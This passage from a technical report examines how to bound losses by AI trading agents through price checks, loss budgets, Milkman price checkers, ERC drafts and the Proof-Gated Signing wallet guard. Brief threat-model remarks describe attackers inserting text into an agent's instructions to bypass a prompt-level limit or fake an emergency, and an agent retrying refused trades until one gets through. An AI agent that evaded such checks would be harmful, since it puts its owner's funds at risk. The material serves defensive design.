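If price changes followed a normal distribution, an unfavourable move would exceed three standard deviations about once in 740 trades. Crypto prices make large jumps more often than that, so the allowance will sometimes be too small. However, adding the parts assumes that the reference error and the price movement both reach their full size against the agent at the same time. If the two are independent and the 0.5% is also a three-standard-deviation figure, the square root of the sum of their squares gives a bound of 1.33%. Adding the parts is easier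 to defend for a feed that can sit near its threshold for hours.

A developer could also reasonably let the bound widen automatically when volatility rises. The bound would still need a fixed ceiling, because an attacker who can cause price swings in a thin market could use them to loosen the check.

### False refusals and false acceptances

A narrower price bound makes the check accept fewer bad trades but refuse more honest ones. The agent can usually retry a refused trade, but it can't undo a bad one on a blockchain.

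Suppose that delaying a good trade costs D, that a bad trade loses L, and that the chance of a trade being bad is p. Refusing is the better choice when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × D, or when

p > D / (D + L).

If a delay costs $25 and a bad trade loses 5%, an agent trading $500,000 should refuse whenever the chance of a bad trade is above 0.1%, while an agent trading $500 should refuse only when it is above 50%. If the large trade is urgent and a delay costs $10,000, its threshold rises to 29%. Nobody knows the chance of a bad trade this exactly, but the formula shows why large trades should have narrower bounds and urgent ones wider bounds. The effect of volatility is less obvious, because it makes honest trades land further from the reference, which favours a wider bound, but also makes delay riskier and a stale price more dangerous.

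The exact width matters little for preventing disasters. The USDC-to-USDT swaps of March 2025 had a combined r of about 0.025, and the $50 million swap of March 2026 had an r of about 0.0007. A bound of 20% would have stopped all of them and would almost never block an honest trade in a liquid token. The choice between 1.5% and 3% matters for small losses that an agent may repeat many times, such as those from sandwich attacks and excessive fees. A developer can use two bounds. For example, the agent could wait and try again if a trade falls outside a 1.5% bound, and stop until a person has reviewed the trade if it falls outside a 10% bound.

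### What stock exchanges have learned from price bands

US stock exchanges have years of data on refused trades. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, they developed a scheme called limit up-limit down. During the main trading day, a share can't trade outside a band around a reference price. According to the LULD Plan, the exchanges' website for the scheme, the reference price is the mean price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

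In October 2023 the exchanges proposed narrowing the band from 10% to 5% for less-traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023) reports the exchanges' finding that, from late 2019 to mid-2021, 101,956 trades took place at prices outside the 5% band but within the 10% band. The narrower band would have prevented trades at those prices. The exchanges estimated the value affected at $36.8 million if all those trades had instead happened at the edge of the narrower band, and $711.1 million if none had happened.

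Ten minutes after 65.2% of these trades, the price was back inside the narrower band, which suggests a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. Refusing those trades would probably have helped. After the other 34.8%, the price had stayed outside the band, so refusing many of those trades would have been a mistake. Jarkowski leads with a higher figure, 75.7%, which is the share of trades after which the midpoint between the best bid and offer had moved back past the trade price. That test is too easy to pass, because a buyer usually pays the offer, which is above the midpoint, so the midpoint can be below the trade price even if nothing has changed.

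The same band also affects far more trades in volatile markets than in calm ones. In the last three months of 2019, the narrower band would have affected about five trades a day. In the first half of 2020, when the pandemic began, it would have affected an average of 736 a day, and 17,785 on the worst day. A fixed bound on an agent's trades would probably produce the same pattern, with almost no refusals for months and then a great many in a few days.

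The exchanges had assigned the wider band by trading volume, using a cutoff of $2 million a day from an earlier rule. They had adopted that rule quickly after the flash crash, without studying whether less-traded funds needed more room. Jarkowski reports that in 2021 those funds, excluding ones that multiply an index's moves, were on average slightly less volatile than large companies' shares, although their band was twice as wide. A developer who widens the bound for every obscure token is likewise assuming that low volume means high volatility. The plan's *Limit Up Limit Down* page, which includes a list of funds dated January 2026, still lists the amendment as a proposal.

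A better reference price can prevent false refusals without widening the bound. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, Hughes studied a change in how the exchanges chose the day's first reference price for securities that don't trade in an opening auction. After the change, trading pauses fell by more than 75%, with the largest decreases among smaller companies' securities and in the first 30 minutes of trading.

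A reference can also get stuck. If no one trades a share for five minutes, the exchanges keep using the old reference. Jarkowski gives the example of a fund whose assets rise in value all morning while nobody trades it. Eventually the lowest offer is above the band, so nobody can buy and the reference never updates. An agent's check has the same problem if it takes its reference from the last trade in a quiet market and blocks the trades that would update it.

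If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it. The pauses are meant to accommodate fundamental price moves, as opposed to mistaken trades and momentary gaps in liquidity (Federal Register, 2013). Most cases don't lead to a pause. In 2021, shares in the 10% group reached the edge of the band about 284 times a day but paused only about 15 times.

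After a refusal, an agent can wait a few seconds, fetch new prices and check again. If independent sources agree on the new price several times in a row, it is probably real. Such agreement is weaker evidence for a thinly traded token, because an attacker may be able to hold the price up for as long as the agent waits.

### Accepting a bad price in an emergency

Sometimes a bad trade is better for the owner than no trade. Suppose an agent has borrowed against ETH, and liquidation would cost its owner 5% of a $500,000 position, or $25,000. If liquidation is otherwise certain, selling the ETH at a 4% loss to repay the loan saves $5,000. If the chance of liquidation is 40%, the expected cost of waiting is 2% of the position, which is still more than the normal bound of 1.48%. A check with no exceptions would block some sales that the owner should want.

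It is difficult to decide who may declare an emergency, because the agent may misjudge the situation and an attacker who can insert text into its instructions can invent one. Under EU rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, someone other than the trader makes this decision. A firm may submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

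That works if somebody is awake, but a loan can go from safe to liquidated in minutes, so an owner might instead write the exception in advance. Separate code would read the state of the loan from the lender's contract. If liquidation was close, the code would allow a sale at up to 5% below the reference price, for no more than the amount needed to make the loan safe. It should use the lender's valuation even if that differs from the market price, because the lender's valuation determines when the loan is liquidated, as the error in Aave's price cap showed.

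The exception still needs a limit, because an attacker may be able to push down the price of the collateral, trigger the emergency rule, and then buy from the agent at the worst price the rule allows.

### Small losses that add up

A bound on each trade doesn't limit the total loss from many trades that pass the check. An agent that loses 1% of its whole balance on each of 100 trades has 36.6% of it left (0.99^100). If it loses the full 1.48% that the check allows each time, half the money is gone after 47 trades, and 22.5% is left after 100.

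An agent that trades too often can lose money this way without an attacker, because it pays fees and price impact on every trade. Tests don't always reveal the problem. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents by simulation, on past data or in live markets, and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. A strategy that looks profitable in a test without these costs may steadily lose money once they are included. An attacker who gains control of an agent can cause the same losses faster by making it swap back and forth between two tokens, taking slightly less than the bound allows on each swap.

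### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through about four million trades averaging roughly 100 shares each, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. A technician copied new code to only seven of them. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that switched that function on. The function had originally used a counter to stop sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

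That morning, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. In 45 minutes the router traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with unintended positions of $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which set off the old function there as well.

Knight's price bound capped an order's limit price at 9.5% from the best price in the market when the order arrived. The cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had come in before the market opened. The SEC points out that the cap wouldn't have stopped mistaken orders anyway when the market price had moved by less than 9.5%. A per-order cap can't detect that the customer's order is already complete.

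Knight also had a limit that could have caught the error. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, and its positions grew by an average of $2 million every second that day. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, so the firm knew how to build them.

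### Limits on the total

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so a customer with a faulty algorithm can't loosen them.

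The rule gives an AI agent's owner only limited protection. It is meant to limit the broker's own exposure, and a customer who pays in full for overpriced shares adds very little to that exposure.

The EU rules are more specific about repetition. *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price limits for each order and over a period, and limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages. A firm must also count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A limit like this on Knight's router would have addressed the fault directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which contains these rules, also calls for alerts during trading and checks afterwards.

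The regulation reproduced in the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run their own price and size checks, so an exchange can still reject an order that passed the firm's checks. The rules specify which controls are required but leave most of the numbers to firms and venues. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance in February 2026 partly because national supervisors were treating pre-trade controls differently from one another (ESMA 2026).

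For an agent's wallet, the closest equivalent is a loss budget. After each trade, the software subtracts the value received from the value given, using the reference prices at that moment, and adds the result to a running total. Trading stops when the total reaches the budget. Proof-Gated Signing, a guard for agents' wallets, keeps such a budget for a whole session. Because each trade is valued at the prices when it happens, a fall in ETH between trades doesn't count against the budget. A rule that halts the agent when its balance has halved can't separate losses on trades from losses caused by falling prices.

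A limit on the total amount traded is simpler. If an agent can trade at most $500,000 a day with a 1.48% bound, it can lose at most $7,400 a day against the reference price. The owner also needs to think about how often such limits reset, because an agent that loses its full budget of 2% every day for 30 days has 54.5% of the money left. A monthly limit, or a requirement that a person restart the agent, prevents daily losses from adding up this way.

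Orders that haven't executed yet also have to count against the budget. If ten orders go out together and the software checks each against the same remaining budget, all ten can pass even though the budget covers only one. The SEC criticised Knight's position limits for ignoring outstanding orders, and the EU rules require firms to include every order in their totals as soon as they send it. A wallet can count outstanding orders by reserving the largest permitted loss when it signs each one and releasing the unused part after the trade.

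Refused trades should also count towards a rate limit. Algithami notes that language models can give different outputs for identical inputs, so an agent that keeps trying may propose a slightly different trade each time, against slightly different prices. If a bad trade has a 5% chance of getting through each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

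## Checking the price inside the transaction

A price bound protects the owner only if the agent can't bypass it and it still applies when the trade executes. A developer can put the bound in the agent's instructions, in a program between the agent and the market, in the service that signs transactions, or in the smart contract that carries out the trade.

| Where the bound sits | Who can get around it | Latest price it can use |
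|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | The agent, by mistake, or anyone who can insert text into its instructions | The last quote the agent fetched |
| A program between agent and market | Whoever runs the program, or the agent if it has another way to trade | The price just before signing |
| The signing service | Whoever controls the service or has a copy of the key | The price at signing |
| The executing contract | Whoever can change the contract or its settings, or the agent if its wallet can trade elsewhere | The price at execution |

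A line in a prompt such as "never lose more than 3%" is easy to add, but it relies on the model to catch its own mistakes. A separate program does the arithmetic reliably and can reject bad data. For example, the price guard in Docs.rs' *fynd-core 0.76.0*, code that routes trades between blockchain exchanges, returns an error if its price data is more than 30 seconds old. But an agent that also has the wallet's key can bypass this check.

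A signing service keeps the key away from the agent. The execution price isn't known at signing, but the service can reject any transaction that lacks a minimum output based on an independent reference price. The exchange's contract then enforces that minimum. If the trade executes 12 seconds after signing, the formula in the last section allows only 0.11% for price movement, so an agent that trades within seconds gains little by having a contract read the reference price instead. The signing service can also use prices from centralised exchanges, which a contract can't query directly.

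A check in the contract is more useful when the delay is long, or when the owner doesn't want to trust the signing service's price. It still needs a permission rule, because an agent whose wallet can trade on any exchange may never call the contract that contains the check.

### MetaMask's swap adapter

MetaMask, a crypto wallet, lets a user delegate limited powers over an account to someone else. *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze, 2025) audits a contract through which a delegate can swap the user's tokens. The delegate must present swap instructions signed by MetaMask's own service, and the contract checks the signature and its expiry time. After the swap, the contract calculates how many tokens arrived and forwards them to the user without checking that the number meets a minimum.

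The auditors rated this a medium issue, which on their scale means it should be fixed but isn't a security vulnerability. They recommended adding a minimum output. MetaMask acknowledged the finding and replied: "We are trusting the MetaSwap API to give proper swap data, including slippage." It added that it doesn't support deflationary tokens, which can deduct part of the amount on each transfer.

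That answer has some merit. The signature stops a delegate from making up instructions, and the auditors say the underlying swap contract should have its own minimum. But the delegate still chooses which swap to request. If MetaMask's service accurately quotes a terrible price and signs the instructions, this contract has no check that would reject the swap. The auditors also found that a delegate could reuse the same signed instructions until they expired, and MetaMask said that was fine.

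The recommended fix would solve only part of the problem, because it adds a place for the minimum but doesn't specify who supplies it. A careless agent could supply zero. If MetaMask's service supplied the number, the same company would choose the trade and set the minimum used to check it.

Some companies claim to have solved this. Orbs, for example, sells an execution service for AI agents in which its network provides signed prices, contracts enforce price conditions, and the network co-signs trades that pass. The company says "every trade is independently verified on-chain". The price limit would correctly be enforced inside the transaction, but Orbs also handles the routing and execution, so one fault could affect both the trade and the price used to check it. The $2.2 billion of trading since 2022 that the company cites comes from its earlier products, and the agent service is still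 in beta.

### Trades that wait for a vote

The longest delays between a decision and a trade occur at DAOs, organisations that keep their money in smart contracts and vote on how to spend it. Smaller groups also face delays when several people must sign. The explainer *Milkman* describes how staff at Yearn, an investment service on Ethereum, would create a sell order and collect three signatures. By the time the third person had signed, the order's minimum output was out of range and they had to start again.

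Suppose a DAO votes to sell 10,000 ETH at $2,500 each, and the vote takes a week. With 60% annual volatility, an allowance of three standard deviations is

3 × 60% × √(7 / 365) = 24.9%.

A fixed minimum that loose would allow a loss of $6.2 million on a $25 million trade. With a tighter minimum, 3% below the starting price, the trade can't execute if ETH falls by 5% during the vote. If ETH rises by 20% instead, the same minimum ends up 19% below the market price.

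### How Milkman works

Milkman is a contract that lets the seller name a price checker instead of setting a minimum price. The price checker is a separate contract that compares the order with a reference price when the order executes. Milkman works with CoW Protocol, an exchange where users sign orders and solvers compete to execute them.

Suppose a DAO wants to sell 200 ETH for USDC at no more than 3% below the reference price. Based on the source code that Etherscan (2022) publishes, the trade works as follows.

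The DAO sends Milkman the amount, the two tokens, the recipient, the address of a price checker and the checker's settings, in this case 3%. Milkman creates a copy of itself for this one order and moves the 200 ETH into it. The copy stores a hash, a short code computed from the order's details that would change if any of them did.

A bot outside the blockchain sees the request, gets a fresh quote and posts an ordinary CoW order. The bot chooses the order's minimum output, say 495,000 USDC. Solvers then compete, and the winner submits a trade to CoW's settlement contract.

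Before that contract can take the ETH, it needs the seller's signature, but the seller here is a contract and has no private key to sign with. The Ethereum standard *EIP 1271* lets a contract approve a message through a function instead, and the result can depend on the time or the current state of the blockchain. Milkman's function calls the price checker to test whether the order's minimum is acceptable. If ETH is at $2,500, the reference value is 500,000 USDC and the checker requires more than 485,000, so a minimum of 495,000 passes. The function also recalculates the hash, which stops the bot from substituting a less strict checker or a different recipient.

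If everything matches, the settlement contract takes the ETH and pays the USDC to the recipient. According to *Milkman*, the whole process takes one to five minutes.

The checker tests the order's minimum, not the amount the solver actually pays. If the bot had posted a minimum of 480,000 USDC, the checker would have refused the order even if a solver was offering 499,000. The seller is protected because the checker requires the minimum to be close to the market price and CoW ensures that the seller receives at least that minimum.

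A comment in Milkman's code gets the comparison backwards. It suggests checking that the exchange SushiSwap would pay at least 90% of the order's minimum, which would be true of any order with a minimum of zero. The code of the Chainlink checker, also on Etherscan, has it the right way round:

minimum output > reference output × (1 − tolerance).

In a 2023 grant application, Milkman's developer reports two early uses (charlesndalton, *Grant Application*). ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, sold 10,000 ETH for about $16.5 million in February 2023 to cover two years of payroll. Aave swapped about $2 million of tokens that July. CoW Protocol's *What is Milkman?* gives the total as over $20 million.

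### Which checkers are independent

For a widely traded token, the Chainlink checker is the most independent of the three main types, because a Chainlink price usually combines many markets. The checker ignores the trade's size, so any price impact counts as a loss.

The SushiSwap checker described in *Milkman* accepts an order only if its minimum output is at least 99% of what SushiSwap would pay for the same tokens. *Milkman* recommends it for selling TOKE, a token whose most liquid markets were on SushiSwap. But a solver selling TOKE will probably trade on SushiSwap too, in which case the check isn't independent.

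SushiSwap's quote also includes the trade's own price impact, so in a market as small as the pool in the first section, the checker would accept 9.4 ETH for 500,000 USDC. The check can show that the seller got about as much as a direct trade on SushiSwap would have given, but not that the trade was worth making.

Tally, a website where DAOs hold votes, uses a Uniswap v3 price checker by default. In its example, a DAO sells 5 COMP with a tolerance of 10%. The checker finds a price of 21 USDT per COMP and sets the minimum at 18.9 USDT, so an offer of 20 USDT per COMP passes. If no pool trades the two tokens directly, Tally combines the prices from two pools, such as COMP to ETH and ETH to USDT. If both prices are 3% too low, the combined price is 5.9% too low.

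Accounts differ on whether this checker reads an average or a current quote. CoW Grants' *TWAP order using milkman* uses it to sell 2 ETH in eight hourly parts at no more than 5% below the pool's price, and gives a Uniswap TWAP (time-weighted average price) as an example of a reference price. charlesndalton describes comparing an order with what the seller "would get from Uniswap", which sounds like a current quote. He wrote Milkman, so his description is more likely to be right. If so, the Uniswap checker has the same weaknesses as the SushiSwap one. Even an average wouldn't be independent of a trade in the same pool.

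He also proposed a checker that would require at least 99% of both the Uniswap and Chainlink figures. This applies the stricter rule from the section on reference prices to two sources.

Whoever places the order also chooses the checker and its tolerance. The Chainlink checker accepts a tolerance of 100%, which lets any minimum above zero pass. Anyone can write a new checker, including one that approves everything. In a DAO, voters can inspect these settings before the trade. An AI agent that places its own orders could choose bad settings, so its owner needs a wallet rule that permits only named checkers with fixed tolerances.

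*ERC-8192*, a proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, takes the choice away from the agent. The owner signs a mandate that limits the loss on each trade and over a set period, and the contract that holds the money enforces both limits. This would also put on the blockchain the kind of loss budget described in the last section.

### Stuck orders and other problems

If the checker refuses an order, the tokens stay safe in the order's contract, but only the account that placed the order can cancel it. According to Tally, a DAO has to put another proposal on the blockchain to get its tokens back. The owner of an agent's wallet could cancel the order with one transaction.

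A Milkman request also has no expiry date. The CoW orders that bots post for it do expire, but a bot can post a new one at any time, and the acceptable price moves with the market. A sale that fails in January could still go through at a fair price in June, when the people who wanted it may no longer remember why.

Small orders need a loose bound to cover the network fee. In Tally's example, the 10% tolerance comes to only 10.5 USDT. Milkman was also awkward to use, as charlesndalton admits. Sellers had to encode the checker's settings by hand, and Aave needed a custom checker and his help.

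He also disclosed a more serious weakness, which could cost a seller about 0.5% to 1% of a trade. Exploiting it would be "fairly trivial", although he knew of nobody who had. He proposed fixing it with a set of checkers that require a zero fee. Milkman's code fixes the total of the amount sold and the fee, but not how that total is divided between them, so whoever posts the order could apparently inflate the fee until the seller's minimum reached the edge of the bound.

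### ERC-8377

*Reference-Relative Slippage Bounds*, Firdani's proposed standard from the earlier section on reference prices, would give all exchange contracts a common way to run a similar check. It dates from 5 August 2026 and is still a draft.

The draft gets its reference price through an older draft, the Common Quote Oracle. *ERC-7726* (alcueca, ruvaag and colleagues, 2024) defines this oracle as a single function that takes an amount of one token and returns the amount of another token with the same value. Because the function returns an amount and not a price, the contract that uses it doesn't have to handle decimals, though whoever connects the price feed still does. The function deliberately doesn't indicate whether the data is valid or recent, so Firdani separately requires an oracle that rejects old prices.

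The rule has two steps:

expected output = reference output × (1 − expected cost)

floor = expected output × (1 − allowed deviation), or a fixed minimum if that is higher.

The expected cost covers the exchange's fee and the price impact that the trader's software predicts. The allowed deviation is how much worse than that the result can be. If 500,000 USDC should buy 200 ETH, an expected cost of 0.8% reduces this to 198.4 ETH, and an allowed deviation of 0.5% sets the minimum at 197.4 ETH.

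The sample code from Ethereum Improvement Proposals first rejects the trade if its deadline has passed, then reads the reference and calculates the floor. It records the recipient's balance, makes the trade and checks the balance again. If the balance has risen by less than the floor, the code cancels the whole transaction. Unlike Milkman's checker, it measures what the recipient received, so it also catches a router that falsely reports a payment or keeps the tokens. The deadline stops a forgotten order from going through after the decision to trade is out of date, which the floor can't do because it moves with the market.

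Firdani's first version had a single tolerance. A reviewer on the forum pointed out that the reference is a mid price, which leaves out fees and price impact, so the tolerance would have to be wide enough to cover them, and an attacker could take any part they didn't use. Firdani then split the tolerance in two.

The split helps against sandwich attacks but can let a large trade through at a bad price. In the main example pool, which pays 166.7 ETH instead of 200, software that predicts the price impact correctly will enter an expected cost of 16.7%, ignoring fees. With a 0.5% deviation, the minimum is then 165.8 ETH, the same as one calculated from the pool's own quote. The trade passes and loses about $83,000. To make the rule a value check, the owner has to cap the expected cost in advance.

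Another participant in the thread asked whether the expected cost should have to match the route. Firdani replied that a trader can't assert a loose figure because the figure has to come from a fresh reference. But neither the draft nor the code enforces that requirement, and the code accepts any figure up to 100%.

The draft's security notes also contradict its code. The notes present the fixed minimum as a fallback for when the oracle fails, but if the oracle returns an error, the swap fails before the code uses the minimum. The minimum is useful when the oracle returns a value that is far too low. For example, if the oracle valued 500,000 USDC at 2 ETH, a fixed minimum of 150 ETH would stop the trade.

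The reviewer's best objection is that a dishonest router can skip its own check, so the trader is protected only when the router is honest. The reviewer suggested putting a separate guard contract in front of any router, which would suit an agent's owner better because the owner could choose the guard. Firdani has tested the code against a simulated attacker who moves the pool's price between signing and execution, and the swap failed as it should. How often the floor would block honest trades is still unknown.

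The floor also covers only one token. The router's trading instructions can call other contracts, and the reviewer warned that thieves have often used such calls to spend tokens that a router already had permission to move. A malicious route could deliver the full 197.4 ETH and take another token in the same transaction. The reviewer asked for a list of approved contracts, which the draft doesn't require.

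## Checking the whole wallet with Proof-Gated Signing

Proof-Gated Signing guards an agent's whole wallet, while a minimum output covers only the token being bought. It checks every token it tracks, as well as payments, spending permissions and ownership. Its developer described it in a September 2026 preprint, a paper released before peer review. A signing service tests the transaction before it goes out, and the wallet's own contract tests the result before it becomes final.

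### State drift

The second test accounts for state drift, a change in the market or in a contract between when a service checks a transaction and when it executes. A simulation runs the proposed transaction against the blockchain's current state. By the time the real transaction executes, the pool may hold different reserves, or a contract's owner may have raised its fee or replaced its code.

One crypto user lost 143.45 ETH, about $460,895, to a change of this kind. According to *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* by Scam Sniffer, a company that makes anti-fraud tools, the wallet's preview showed a tiny incoming payment. The contract's state then changed, and the transaction the user signed about 30 seconds later emptied the wallet. The company recommends that wallets refresh the preview before signing and show how old it is. This would shorten the gap between preview and execution, but some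 time always passes after signing.

*WalletProbe* (2025) found the same weakness in all ten browser wallets and security extensions that offered simulation, including MetaMask's and Coinbase's. Each tool simulates a transaction on its own and can't determine which others will run before it in the same block.

Agents that don't use a blockchain have the problem too. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to study what happens when a file or a server's response changes after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. They rewrote prompts, monitored the state, and fused separate tool calls into one, but together these remedies cut the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. A blockchain allows a stronger remedy, because a contract can cancel a whole transaction if the result breaks a condition.

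Most drift in a busy market is tiny. In *Don't Let MEV Slip*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared quoted and executed prices for 534,198 swaps made through Uniswap's interface. For swaps between ETH and USDC, the average shortfall was 0.07% of the money traded, and 0.11% for swaps above $100,000. About 90% of transactions reached a block within 12 seconds, but the slowest 0.5% waited more than 20 blocks, or about four minutes.

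Some venues also move their prices in a regular pattern. Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis (2026), in *Active Liquidity On Chain*, studied exchanges where one firm sets the prices and trades from its own stock. On Tessera, the largest of these on the Base blockchain, only 39% of trades returned the amount implied by the quote at the end of the previous block. Tessera tends to lower its fee late in a block, when routing software reads the price, and raise it early in the next. Trades returned 0.0108% less than quoted on average, or about $5 on 50,000 USDC.

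These averages are far below the 1% tolerance that Proof-Gated Signing uses in the example below, so ordinary drift in a large market should rarely cause it to cancel an honest trade. They don't measure how often a contract changes enough to empty a wallet. The guard's developer didn't measure drift on real transactions, and calls doing so the most valuable next step.

### From simulation to proof

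Suppose an agent proposes to swap 50,000 USDC for WETH, a version of ETH that has the same value and that contracts can handle like any other token. The guard simulates the transaction and finds that 50,000 USDC would leave the wallet and 19.8 WETH would arrive.

Three kinds of effect lead to a refusal whatever the price. The guard refuses a transaction that

- sends value to an ordinary account that isn't on the owner's approved list,
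- leaves an untrusted contract with permission to spend the wallet's tokens, or
- changes ownership.

These are permission rules. Next comes the value policy:

L ≤ sV + f

V is the value leaving the wallet, and L is the loss, which is V minus the value arriving. The owner chooses s, the share of V that a transaction may lose, and f, a small allowance in dollars. Apart from f, this is the value ratio check from the section on price bounds, with s as the bound. The guard also keeps a loss budget for the whole session and counts each new loss against it.

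In the example, s is 3%, f is $25, and the oracle gives prices of $2,500 for WETH and $1 for USDC. The 19.8 WETH is worth $49,500, so the simulated loss is $500, well below the limit of $1,525. But the guard has to allow for slight errors in the oracle's prices and for the executed trade returning less than the simulated one.

For the prices, it assumes that each true price lies within a band of 0.5% on either side of the oracle's figure. For the outcome, it sets a post-condition, a requirement on the result that cancels the whole transaction if the result doesn't meet it. With a tolerance of 1%, the wallet must receive at least

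19.8 × 0.99 = 19.602 WETH,

and no more than 50,000 USDC may leave.

The guard must now show that any execution within those limits also satisfies the policy, at every price in the band. It hands the question to a constraint checker, which is software that searches for a case that breaks a set of rules and can prove that none exists. For a single swap the proof is short enough to do by hand. Putting the definitions of L and V into the policy gives

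(1 − s) × value leaving − value arriving ≤ f.

The left side is largest when the most USDC leaves, USDC is at its highest price, the least WETH arrives and WETH is at its lowest price. If the policy holds there, it holds everywhere else in the band:

| | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Value leaving | 50,000 × $1.005 = $50,250 |
| Value arriving | 19.602 × $2,487.50 = about $48,760 |
| Loss, L | about $1,490 |
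| Limit, sV + f | 0.03 × $50,250 + $25 = about $1,532 |

The swap passes with about $42 to spare. The constraint checker adds little in a case like this, but the developer expects to need it for policies that link several assets or account for prices that move together.

The 3% limit leaves only about 1.1% for the exchange's fee and the trade's price impact, because price uncertainty takes up about one percentage point and the tolerance another. At this tolerance, the swap would have failed the test if the simulation had returned less than 19.783 WETH.

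After the proof, the service signs the transaction together with its post-conditions. The wallet's contract compares its balances before and after the swap, much as the sample code for Firdani's draft does. The trade goes through if 19.7 WETH has arrived, but if only 19.5 has arrived, the contract cancels the whole transaction and the wallet keeps its 50,000 USDC, less the network fee.

The post-conditions fix token quantities, not values, so the proof is only as current as the prices used in it. At 60% annual volatility, a 0.5% band covers a three-standard-deviation price move for about four minutes, or less if the oracle was already off when the guard read it. If ETH fell by 10% while the transaction waited, 19.602 WETH would still satisfy the post-condition but would be worth only about $44,100. The price checkers in the last section avoid this by reading the reference at execution, but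 a wallet that uses fixed quantities needs a short deadline.

### What it adds to a minimum output

In a plain sandwich attack, a correct minimum output would give the same protection as the post-condition on WETH. But the agent sets the minimum output, and a misled or careless agent can set it to zero. Proof-Gated Signing calculates its own limit regardless of what the agent entered. It also caps how much of every other tracked token can leave the wallet, so a hidden transfer of one of those tokens in the same transaction fails even if all the WETH arrives.

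Other wallets already attach conditions to the result of a transaction. Lighthouse, a program on the Solana blockchain, lets them do so without writing their own contract. In its example, a wallet simulates a transaction that lowers a token balance from 100 to 90, then adds a check on that balance to the transaction. Phantom, a Solana wallet, adds Lighthouse checks to users' transactions to protect them from misleading simulations. Phantom warns developers that a check can make an otherwise successful transaction fail.

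The Stacks blockchain has post-conditions built into its protocol. Stacks' *Post Conditions* explains that the signed transaction lists which tokens may move and how many, and that the contracts it calls can't alter the list. However, according to Hiro's *post conditions*, a guide for Stacks developers, the conditions check only what an address sends and can't guarantee what anyone receives. In the example swap, a post-condition could stop more than 50,000 USDC from leaving but couldn't guarantee that any WETH arrived.

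A condition copied from a simulation has the same flaw as a minimum output copied from a bad quote. Proof-Gated Signing avoids this flaw by not signing any trade that fails the value policy.

### The test

The developer built a small private copy of an Ethereum market with constant-product pools and an oracle with fixed prices. The test had 260 scenarios in 26 families of ten variants each. In 140 of them, from 14 families, an attacker or a dishonest contract would take or destroy some of the wallet's money, or gain control over it. The other 120 were honest transactions. The developer measured harm by tracking where the money went, because checking transactions against the guard's own policy would have made the guard look better than it was.

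| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed | Money taken or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of approved addresses | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value policy, without post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

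The list of approved addresses prevented more attacks than simulation did, mainly because most of the attacks in the test used unknown contracts. It also blocked honest pools that weren't on the list. The simulation and value policy alone removed 93% of the dollar losses, and the full guard removed 99.7%. These figures depend heavily on how large the developer made each scenario, but they suggest that a simple value check prevents most very large losses.

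State drift, which occurred in 50 of the harmful scenarios, accounts for most of the remaining difference. Simulation without post-conditions missed all 50, although each simulation was accurate when it ran. The approved list missed 40 and caught the other 10 only because the contract whose code changed happened not to be on the list.

With Proof-Gated Signing, no attacker gained anything in those 50. In 30, the change left the wallet with less than its post-conditions required, and the contract cancelled the transaction. In ten more, the wallet sent exactly the intended payment but the payee received only 10% to 70% of it. The wallet's own balance doesn't show that kind of loss, so the guard caught it with a separate requirement on what the payee receives. All ten went through when that requirement was removed.

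In the last ten, another trader read the guard's limits in the pending transaction and tried to take as much as they allowed. Without the guard, the trader made between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. With it, the trader would have had to pay the pool's 0.3% fee twice to exploit a tolerance of 1%, and no variant was profitable, so the wallet's transactions executed normally.

That result depends on the pools and trade sizes in the test. In general, someone who can see the limits can take up to about the tolerance, which is 0.198 WETH ($495) in the example swap.

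### Gas and delay

Checking balances on the blockchain uses extra gas. Median gas use for honest transactions rose from 89,900 units to 131,000, and the median increase was 41,100 units, or 46%. At $2,500 per ETH, the developer puts the extra cost at $0.10 when gas is cheap (one billionth of an ETH per unit), $1.03 at ten times that price and $3.08 at thirty times. The extra gas is roughly the same for trades of any size.

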